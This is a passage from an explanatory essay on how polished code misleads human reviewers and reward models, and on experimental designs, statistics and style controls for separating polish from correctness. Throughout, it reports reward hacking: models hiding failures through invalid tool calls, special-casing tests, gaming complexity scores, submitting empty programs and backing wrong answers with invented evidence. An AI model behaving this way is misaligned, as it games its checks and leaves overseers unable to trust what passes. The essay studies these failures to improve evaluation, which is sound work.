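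Their failed replication concerned the other half of the original study, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. One reward model in that half was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. After training, false acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, and the model supported wrong answers with invented evidence that evaluators found convincing. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer resembles a persuasive explanation of broken code, so this result is more relevant to the worry about polish than the programming result is.

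But the answering model saw so little of each story that it could not have known the answer to about 87% of the questions, and the reward models didn't see the story at all. Sounding convincing was almost the only way to earn a higher reward. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing text and switched to a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not measure whether people were still misled. In another run, they kept the new model but cut the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared, so the change of model mattered as well as the missing text.

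Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information on purpose, because people who judge AI output in practice don't have time to read long documents either. They also argued that truncation is realistic, since many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. That is a fair defence of studying such conditions, though the original paper did not mention them. But it also means the experiment is weaker evidence about developers who give their models the whole problem.

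### Products trained on accepted suggestions

Some companies train models on their own customers' approvals. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company updates Tab every couple of hours using records of which suggestions people accept.

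In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make the suggestion only if p is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion. Correctness matters in the simplified version only to the extent that it affects p. If tidier code were more acceptable to users, this reward would favour it.

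The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The simplest explanation is that the model learned not to make suggestions that users were likely to reject. The post reports no measure of correctness, so we can't tell whether the accepted code became better, worse or tidier.

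GitHub's figures for a similar feature follow the same pattern. In a post on Copilot's next edit suggestions, GitHub reports that the November 2025 release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate than the version it replaced. That implies about 4% fewer accepted suggestions overall. GitHub trains this model on an AI grader's scores instead of on acceptances. The grader scores each edit on whether it is correct and whether its display in the editor is easy to read, so presentation is an explicit part of the reward. GitHub does not publish separate scores for correctness and readability.

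A developer's acceptance of a suggestion is weak evidence that the code works. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) acknowledges that the nine users in its study may have accepted poor suggestions, or rejected useful ones because of their style. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as accepted only if the user presses Tab within ten seconds. Few people could test a suggestion in that time, so the reward depends mostly on a first impression.

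The clearest published case of a model learning a surface feature from its reward also comes from GitHub. *The road to better completions* reports that an early version of the company's reinforcement learning led its code completion model to write overlong suggestions with too many comments. GitHub called this reward hacking and added rules that penalise unnecessary comments.

GitHub's post shows that reinforcement learning can add comments that developers don't want. But the rewards were for quality, relevance and helpfulness, and GitHub doesn't say whether user acceptances contributed to them or whether the heavily commented code was less correct. GitHub also says that focusing on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. If so, acceptance and the early reward pushed length in opposite directions, and the effect on polish depends on what the reward measures.

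What users do after accepting code is a better signal of its quality than the acceptance itself. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters remain in the code. Cursor does something similar for Composer, its agent for larger tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' responses into rewards, with a new version possible every five hours. In an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

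Composer learned to exploit its rewards. At first the training data left out any attempt in which it made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting. It later learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Neither trick made the code more polished. Another example of reward hacking in the post is splitting code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. This would make the code look tidier, whereas the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment had fewer functions.

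Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with when the judges are real users who need their software to work. Their argument is convincing for faults that users notice, but Composer typically receives its feedback within an hour. A function with an SQL injection flaw could remain in the codebase for years without a complaint and count as a success throughout.

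### Tracking tidiness and correctness separately

A direct test would train one model on reviewers' approvals and another on thorough tests, then compare the comments, length, readability and correctness of their code. No published study seems to have done this. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that reward models were among the least studied sources of feedback for readability, speed or security. Only 70 of the studies measured any of these qualities other than the one they were trying to improve. Nearly three in ten results in which a technique improved its target came with no report on correctness.

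The word "preference" in a paper's title can also be misleading. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of better and worse programs, which they built from APPS according to properties such as correctness, security and conciseness rather than from reviewers' choices.

The nearest experiments use automated checks of code quality in place of approval. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with a reward for passing tests, a reward for having no detected quality problem, or the average of the two. The main quality checks were a detector for SQL injection in database tasks and MyPy, which checked programming problems from APPS for maintainability problems such as missing type annotations, the labels that show readers what kind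 of value a variable holds. Python normally ignores these labels when it runs a program, so they are partly surface polish, although MyPy also finds mismatched types that can cause real errors.

These are the results for the largest model they trained, which has 7 billion parameters:

| Reward | Database tasks: passed tests | Database tasks: no injection flaw found | APPS: passed tests | APPS: no maintainability problem found |
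|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 59.0% | 15.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 66.7% | 15.0% |
| Quality only | 63.5% | 100% | 56.5% | 94.4% |
| Both | 85.9% | 100% | 66.7% | 92.3% |

On the APPS problems, rewarding quality alone raised the share of clean programs from 16% to 94%. The share that worked fell by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance, whereas training with the other rewards improved correctness.

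The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, did worse under the quality-only reward: 99.8% of its APPS programs were clean, but the share that worked fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. In early experiments on other tasks, a quality-only reward led the model to submit empty programs or nothing but comments, which contain no detectable faults. Approval-based training is unlikely to produce this result, because human reviewers would reject an empty program. The larger model's milder result is probably a better guide to the effects of approval-based training, though it also comes from training with an automated checker.

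Kadam combined the two kinds of reward in a newer experiment, rewarding two of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models only for programs that passed their tests and in which analysis tools found no problems. The table compares each model before and after this training. In both cases, the model wrote four programs per task, and one was chosen using a ranking based on simple tests and analysis tools.

| | Gemma 4 31B, before | Gemma 4 31B, after | Gemma 4 26B, before | Gemma 4 26B, after |
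|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 19.2 | 12.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Complexity score per function | 8.9 | 8.4 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| AI judge's readability score, out of 5 | 4.48 | 4.51 | 4.27 | 4.44 |
| HumanEval+ problems solved | 94.0% | 88.3% | 86.4% | 92.9% |
| Recent contest problems solved | 29.1% | 28.1% | 24.1% | 22.8% |

Training cut the number of issues by about a third but barely changed the complexity and readability scores, which were not part of the reward. A developer who looked only at the issue count would have overestimated how much readability improved. Correctness did not change consistently. Scores moved in opposite directions on HumanEval+, an older benchmark that the models had probably seen in training, and the small declines on recent contest problems were within the margin of error.

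A model's answers can grow longer during training for reasons other than learning to please reviewers. Kadam cites Singhal and others, who found that much of the reward gained in RLHF on prose came from longer answers. But Kadam also cites Liu and others, who found that GRPO, an algorithm common in test-based training, can itself lengthen answers, especially wrong ones. To show that rewarding approval makes code longer, researchers would need to compare it with a different reward under the same algorithm.

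### What tests reward and what they leave out

Developers can reward correctness without relying on human approval by running the code. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which the model writes a program and the training system runs it on hidden test cases and rewards it if it passes. A false comment that the input "has already been validated" earns no reward under this method.

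Training on test results requires tests, which take a lot of work to write. *CodeScaler* (2026) replaces them during training with a reward model that scores code without running it. The paper acknowledges that this makes reward hacking more likely. A reward model may give a respectable score to a program that can't run, which a test would reject, so the method needs extra rules to penalise answers without a usable program. Scoring code without running it therefore leaves more room for the code's appearance to affect the reward.

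Tests also cover only what their writers thought to check. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, tests-only training raised the share of working database programs from 65% to 87%, but the share with no injection flaw fell from 88% (75 of 85 test tasks) to 6% (5 of 85). The tests checked only whether a program returned the right rows, and a query with an injection flaw can do that, so the reward didn't discourage the flaw. Yao and colleagues designed their detector to err on the side of reporting flaws, but that alone can't explain such a large change.

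This effect varies by task. On a broader set of security problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's share of programs with no detected flaw fell only from 39% to 35% under tests-only training. Speed can also suffer when training doesn't reward it. *RLPF* (2026) reports that a model trained only on correctness passed the tests on 50% of tasks, but more than a third of the passing programs were no faster than the baseline.

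Models can exploit tests too. Kadam cites a benchmark designed to detect programs that special-case their tests, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. Cursor reports unexpected reward hacking when its Composer 2.5 model had to rebuild features deleted from real codebases, with the original tests as the reward. Replacing approval with tests removes the direct reward for looking correct, but still rewards incorrect code that passes.

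A test-based reward gives the same score to any two programs that pass every test. It doesn't reward a model for choosing `username` over `n`, or for explaining an unusual decision in a comment. Someone still has to decide what counts as readable, and programmers disagree about it, as Mokhova and colleagues found for comments. Human preferences are a reasonable guide to readability because polish is part of what people are judging.

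How a developer combines the rewards for correctness and quality matters. Yao and colleagues averaged them, so a program that ran but failed every test could earn 0.5 if the detector found no quality problems. A program that passed every test but had one detected problem also earned 0.5, which is a disproportionate penalty for something like a missing type annotation. The method still worked well in their experiments, probably because most of the quality problems were easy to fix without breaking the program.

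*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends using preferences for secondary goals and, where possible, counting them only when the code passes its tests. A polished program that fails its tests would then get no reward for polish. This doesn't help when the tests miss a flaw. If the only test of `find_users_by_name` looks up `alice`, the polished version with the injection flaw passes and is still rewarded for its tidy layout and reassuring comment.

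## How an evaluation can separate polish from correctness

Evaluators can vary polish at random, remove it, adjust for it afterwards, or give reviewers better evidence than the code's appearance. Only random variation measures how much polish affects reviewers' judgments. The other methods are meant to reduce that effect, and each has drawbacks.

| Control | Main cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
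| Random assignment of plain and polished versions | Several versions of each program and hundreds of judgements | The rewriting changes what the code does |
| Normalisation, which puts all code into one style | Little for layout, much more for comments | It removes information along with decoration |
| Style control of votes | Thousands of votes | It removes real quality that goes together with style |
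| Instructions to look for one kind of fault | Almost nothing | Reviewers may raise more false alarms or neglect other faults |
| Running the code on hidden tests | Writing the tests | The tests miss a flaw |
| AI-written critiques | Time spent checking false alarms | Reviewers trust a critique that is wrong or incomplete |

### Four versions of each program

To measure the effect of polish, an experimenter needs each program in four versions: correct or flawed, and plain or polished. For the database function in the SQL injection example, the correct plain version would be:

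```python
def get(db, n):
    q = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(q, (n,)).fetchall()
```

The two polished versions should use the same names, layout and docstring, and differ only in how the user's name reaches the database. Neither should include the comment that `username` "has already been validated", because it makes a claim about safety. An experimenter who wants to study false assurances can add them as a separate condition.

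No reviewer should see the same problem twice, since someone who has read the correct version will spot the flaw more easily. One solution is to divide the reviewers into four groups:

| Group | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct, plain | Correct, polished | Flawed, plain | Flawed, polished |
| B | Correct, polished | Flawed, plain | Flawed, polished | Correct, plain |
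| C | Flawed, plain | Flawed, polished | Correct, plain | Correct, polished |
| D | Flawed, polished | Correct, plain | Correct, polished | Flawed, plain |

Every problem appears in all four versions, so an unusually hard problem can't make polish look better or worse.

All four versions should carry the same author label. One test manager told Khojah and colleagues that they paid little attention to code labelled as AI-written unless they had extra time.

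### Checking that polishing changed nothing else

Rewriting a program for readability can remove a check that looks like clutter. Zietsman (2026) warns that AI agents can silently remove guard clauses and the handling of unusual inputs this way. If this happened to a correct program, the experimenter would count a flawed program as correct.

An experimenter can easily check that polishing changed only the layout and comments. Python's parser produces a syntax tree that omits comments and spacing, so the trees of the plain and polished versions should match once the experimenter deletes the docstrings. If the polished version also has new variable names, the experimenter can apply the same renaming to the plain version's tree before comparing. Renaming can still break code elsewhere, since a program that calls `get(db, n="alice")` will fail if the polished version renames the parameter `n`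 to `username`.

Changes to structure, such as splitting one function into two, need tests to check that both versions give the same outputs and errors on thousands of random inputs. The two flawed versions should fail on exactly the same inputs. Random inputs will almost never include an SQL injection, so a security flaw also needs a test that attempts the attack.

The experimenter should also confirm that people notice the polish. Raters outside the main experiment can compare the readability of the two versions.

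### How many judgements the experiment needs

A common target is 80% power at the 5% level, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a one-in-twenty risk of a false positive when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the false acceptance rates for plain and polished code, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgements of flawed code.

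Judgements by the same reviewer are not independent, because some reviewers are more lenient than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from such differences. If each reviewer sees only plain or only polished code and judges m flawed programs, the experimenter has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten flawed programs per reviewer and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9:

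| Rise in false acceptance | Independent judgements per arm | After multiplying by 1.9 | Reviewers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 48% | 112 | 213 | 22 |
| 30% to 40% | 353 | 671 | 68 |

Each reviewer would also judge about ten correct programs. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of program pairs, a judgement took 7.8 minutes on average. At that pace, reviewers would need about 114 hours in total to detect the larger rise and 354 hours to detect the smaller one.

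The arrangement with four groups needs fewer reviewers. Each reviewer sees both plain and polished code, so a lenient reviewer raises the approval rate for both. If polish affects all reviewers equally, the multiplier falls to about 1 − ρ, or 0.9, and a total of 21 reviewers rather than 44 could detect the larger rise. But reviewers who see both styles may guess what the experiment is about, or distrust plain code because it contrasts with the polished code.

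The value of 0.1 for ρ is a guess, which should be replaced with an estimate from a pilot study. The experiment also needs many different problems, because two hundred judgements of the same three bugs would mostly show how polish affects those three bugs.

Detecting a change in discrimination can take more judgements. In the invented case where polish makes reviewers worse at telling correct code from flawed code, d′ falls from 1.37 to 0.78. Detecting that fall takes about 165 independent judgements in each of the four cells, and detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many. Discrimination may therefore have changed even if a small experiment finds no significant change in d′.

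### Reporting acceptance, discrimination and confidence

The false acceptance rate tells a team how many more bugs to expect from polished code, and d′ and c help to explain why. When each reviewer judges only a few programs, the experimenter can estimate all of these from one regression:

P(approve) = Φ(a + b·C + e·S + f·C·S)

Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. C is ½ for correct code and −½ for flawed code, and S is 1 for polished code and 0 for plain. b is d′ for plain code, f is the change in d′ that polish causes, and −e is the change in c. Adding terms for each reviewer and each problem accounts for lenient reviewers and difficult programs, and also avoids the infinite z-values that appear when a reviewer approves everything.

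An evaluation should report reviewers' confidence separately from their accuracy, with one average for right verdicts and another for wrong ones. Polish might make reviewers more confident in their wrong verdicts without making them wrong more often. They might then be less likely to ask a colleague for a second look.

### What normalisation destroys

An evaluator who wants fairer verdicts but doesn't need to measure the effect of polish can give every program the same style before anyone reads it. An autoformatter, which lays out code by fixed rules, does part of this in seconds. The evaluator can then delete all comments or rewrite them to one standard. The evaluator can also remove the explanation around the code, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* by keeping only the largest block of code from each ChatGPT answer.

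Even reformatting can affect whether reviewers find a bug. This invented Java code looks as if only an administrator can delete an account:

```java
if (user.isAdmin())
    log(user);
    deleteAccount(target);
```

Java ignores indentation, and without braces the `if` applies only to the next line, so anyone can delete the account. An autoformatter would unindent the last line and make the mistake much easier to see. Reviewers would then catch a bug they might have missed in the original, so the evaluator would underestimate how often such code gets through.

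Deleting comments removes false assurances, but it can also remove the only statement of what the code should do. In one of Zietsman's experiments, Claude reviewed functions that broke specialist rules, such as how to divide an insurance premium over a year. The docstrings originally stated the rules, so Claude only had to compare the code with its documentation. To fix this, Zietsman replaced the docstrings with neutral descriptions. Claude still caught three of the five bugs in all five runs, but it missed one, a mistake in estimating interest rates, every time.

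In a later experiment, one AI reviewer found a bug in all five runs, but in only two of five after Zietsman deleted an unused import from the code. The import was a clue to the kind of date calculation the function needed, though with so few runs, some of the drop could be due to chance. Many tools that tidy code delete unused imports automatically.

Rewriting comments to one standard keeps more information, but it is slower and requires judgement. An accurate comment on the flawed database function might reveal the flaw to the reviewer by stating that the function pastes unchecked text into the query, while a vague comment would leave out something a careful author would have mentioned.

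An evaluator can test several styles instead of choosing one. *The Stylistic Blind Spot* describes BenchPrism, a tool that generates versions of benchmark code in different styles, and reports that AI models performed inconsistently across them. Having people judge ten versions takes much more work than running a model on them.

An evaluator who sees only normalised code can't judge how readable the original was. If readability matters too, a separate group of reviewers should rate the original code for it.

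### Style control for votes

Preference votes come from code that nobody has normalised, so researchers adjust for style afterwards. Style control adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(i beats j) = σ(βᵢ − βⱼ + γ·(zᵢ − zⱼ))

As before, β is a model's strength. The term z contains the style features of its answer, such as length, and γ measures how much voters reward each one. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns the total into a probability. If γ is zero, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The ranking uses only β, which estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same style.

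Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, introduced the method in August 2024. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang measured the length of each answer and counted its headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two answers being compared by the sum of their values, so that 20 extra tokens count for more when both answers are short. The result is about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20.

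Length affected votes much more than the formatting features did. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

In April 2025, Arena added emoji count and tone to its style control. An AI model classified each answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. With these additions, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators also said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The ranking changes suggest that style control can partly correct for a model tuned to win votes, at least where the tuning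 affects measured features.

Arena has kept changing its adjustments. Its *Leaderboard Changelog*, with entries up to October 2026, records that the leaderboard for search answers went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 Arena began correcting two further biases in a new type of vote, which it collects by turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. The corrections apply to the text, image-understanding, search and document leaderboards.

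Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. But all these features were designed for chat. Two programs of the same length would have the same values for Arena's original four features even if one had clear names and the other had names like `n`. An adjustment for code would need features such as the share of lines that are comments, the length of names, and the length of the accompanying explanation.

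### How adjustment can overcorrect

Style control can also remove credit that a model earned for correct code. It estimates γ by checking whether a model wins more often than usual when its answer is, say, clearer than usual. This works if clarity and correctness vary independently. But a model may write clearer code when it has a correct solution, and then voters who care only about correctness will seem to reward clarity.

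In this invented example, both models are more often correct when their code is clear:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs that are clear | 80% | 30% |
| Correct when clear | 78% | 68% |
| Correct when unclear | 38% | 28% |
| Correct overall | 70% | 40% |

Suppose voters ignore clarity. When one program is correct and the other is flawed, they choose the correct one 88% of the time, and otherwise they pick at random. Model A then wins 61% of the votes. It wins only 54% when both programs are equally clear, and style control gives roughly this smaller lead. Model A is correct 30 percentage points more often than Model B, but the adjusted ranking reflects only about 10 of those points.

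Even if the better model wrote clearer code on average, the adjustment would do no harm in this example if each model's clear and unclear programs were equally likely to be correct, because γ would be close to zero. If a model writes everything in the same style, as some coding agents do with their descriptions, the votes contain little information for estimating γ.

An evaluator who has test results can check for overcorrection by adding correctness to the regression as a feature. In the example, γ would then drop to about zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and they propose randomised trials to separate length from quality.

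Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida measured a similar trade-off in reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) compares ways of correcting an existing reward model's preference for long answers. One method subtracts a fixed penalty for each character, and another estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts that estimate. The table shows how often one reward model then preferred the right answer on RM-Bench, a test of resistance to style:

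| Adjustment | More stylish answer is right | More stylish answer is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimated length effect removed | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Removing the estimated effect of length fixed many of the reward model's errors caused by style, but it created about as many new errors in cases where the longer answer was better. The fixed penalty changed less and did slightly better on the overall score, which also includes a middle category. An evaluator who tested only cases where polish was misleading would have chosen to remove the length effect and wrongly concluded that this made the reward model much more accurate.

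### Telling reviewers what to look for

Reviewers miss some flaws because they are looking for something else. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional software engineers, to review a 160-line Java change with two deliberately added vulnerabilities. The change wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method. The researchers randomly gave each reviewer no special instructions, an instruction to look for security problems, or that instruction with either a general 22-item checklist or a seven-item one tailored to the change.

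| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper gives 61% for the last figure, but its own count is 28 of 41.)

Braz and colleagues report that security instructions multiplied reviewers' odds of finding a vulnerability by eight. Only 8 of the 33 reviewers without instructions found at least one vulnerability (24%), compared with 84 of the 117 who received them (72%). The probability therefore tripled, which is still a very large effect for a one-sentence instruction.

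Neither checklist significantly improved detection further. But with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 30 percentage points or more. It rules out a dramatic benefit from checklists, but they could still have a smaller, useful one.

Every reviewer saw flawed code, and the paper doesn't report false alarms, so the instruction may have led reviewers to examine the relevant lines, or it may have made them more willing to call anything a vulnerability. Reviewers' explanations suggest the former. One who had received no instruction admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". A reviewer with that focus would find little to object to in polished code.

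Nobody has tested whether such instructions reduce the effect of polish, though they would be easy to add to the four-version experiment. In the meantime, evaluators should publish the exact wording of their instructions, since a single sentence can change detection rates by more than most of the polish effects reported in this literature.

### Running the code and hidden tests

Voters in BigCodeArena could run the code, but most tried the programs only briefly. A hidden test suite is more thorough and gives every program the same inputs. If the evaluator reports test results and readability ratings separately, a program's polish can't make up for a wrong answer.

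LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* describes a coding leaderboard that scores web applications separately for functionality, usability, and how well they match the request. Separate questions are easy to add, but a voter who likes the look of an application may still rate its functionality higher.

AI agents can spend longer trying out an application than most voters do. Arena reports that agents judge an application better when they click through it first. An automated judge that only reads the code still needs tests as a check. Faros AI's *The effort halo* found that the company's own judge gave failed patches higher scores when they were written in certain styles.

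In Zietsman's three experiments, short executable specifications (a kind of test) caught all 15 planted bugs. AI reviewers caught all the textbook bugs, but all four models in the last experiment missed a violation of a medical coding rule in every run. However, the specifications were written for bugs whose location was already known, an advantage real test writers don't have.

### AI-written critiques

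An AI model can also point out possible bugs for a person to check. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues presented in 2024, was an early example. This model from the GPT-4 family read a request and a program and commented on particular lines.

To train and test CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered code without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers used inserted bugs partly because style affects people's preferences between critiques. When the bug is known, a rater can check whether a well-written critique identifies it.

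CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because they lacked specialist knowledge and the bugs were hard.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques contained more of them. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false reports. The paper's abstract says that raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of naturally occurring errors to human critiques in 63% of cases, but OpenAI's announcement says the comparison was with ChatGPT's critiques. This discrepancy doesn't affect the result for inserted bugs.

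These experiments measured the quality of critiques, not whether having a critique made people less likely to approve flawed code. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off* (2026), a controlled study found that AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues but no more serious ones, and neither saved time nor increased their confidence. The reviews also changed which parts of the code the experts looked at. A review full of small complaints could therefore draw attention away from a serious bug.

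OpenAI's later reviewer was designed to leave out such complaints. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer as a version of GPT-5-Codex that can read the whole codebase and run code. Both abilities helped it find more critical problems with fewer false alarms. The developers chose to let it miss some bugs because they expected programmers to ignore a reviewer that was often wrong.

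Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This acceptance rate has the same weakness as approval of code, because an author may follow a confident but mistaken comment. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, which is better evidence, but they give no figures. The reviewer found a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in code by Codex, which shares the reviewer's underlying model.

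Newer AI reviewers can also find fault with code that meets its requirements. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers* (2026) examines this error, called overcorrection, in models that have to explain their verdicts and suggest fixes. An evaluation of AI critiques therefore needs to include correct programs as well as faulty ones.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean AI review as a guarantee of safety. If they do, the review will affect approval much as a reassuring comment does. Evaluators can test for this by including programs whose flaws the AI reviewer missed and comparing how often people approve them with and without its review.

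### A reporting checklist

Readers also need to know where the reference answers came from, so that they can allow for blind spots the models may share. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) discloses that, for one research question, Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the reference answers even though it was one of the models being tested. Two Claude models then classified the reviews, and no person checked their classifications.

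Anyone who publishes human judgements of code should report:

- the exact question and instructions, including whether reviewers judged correctness, security, readability or overall preference
- how the researchers established ground truth, and any part that AI models played in it
- the number of correct and flawed programs, and the kinds of flaw
- how the plain and polished versions differed, and how the researchers checked that they behaved alike
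- the author label, the time limit, and whether reviewers could run code or see tests and AI critiques
- the number of reviewers, problems and judgements, with all exclusions and the method of handling repeated judgements
- approval rates for correct and flawed code in each condition, with raw counts, d′, c and margins of error
- confidence for right and wrong verdicts separately
- any normalisation or style control, with the results before and after it
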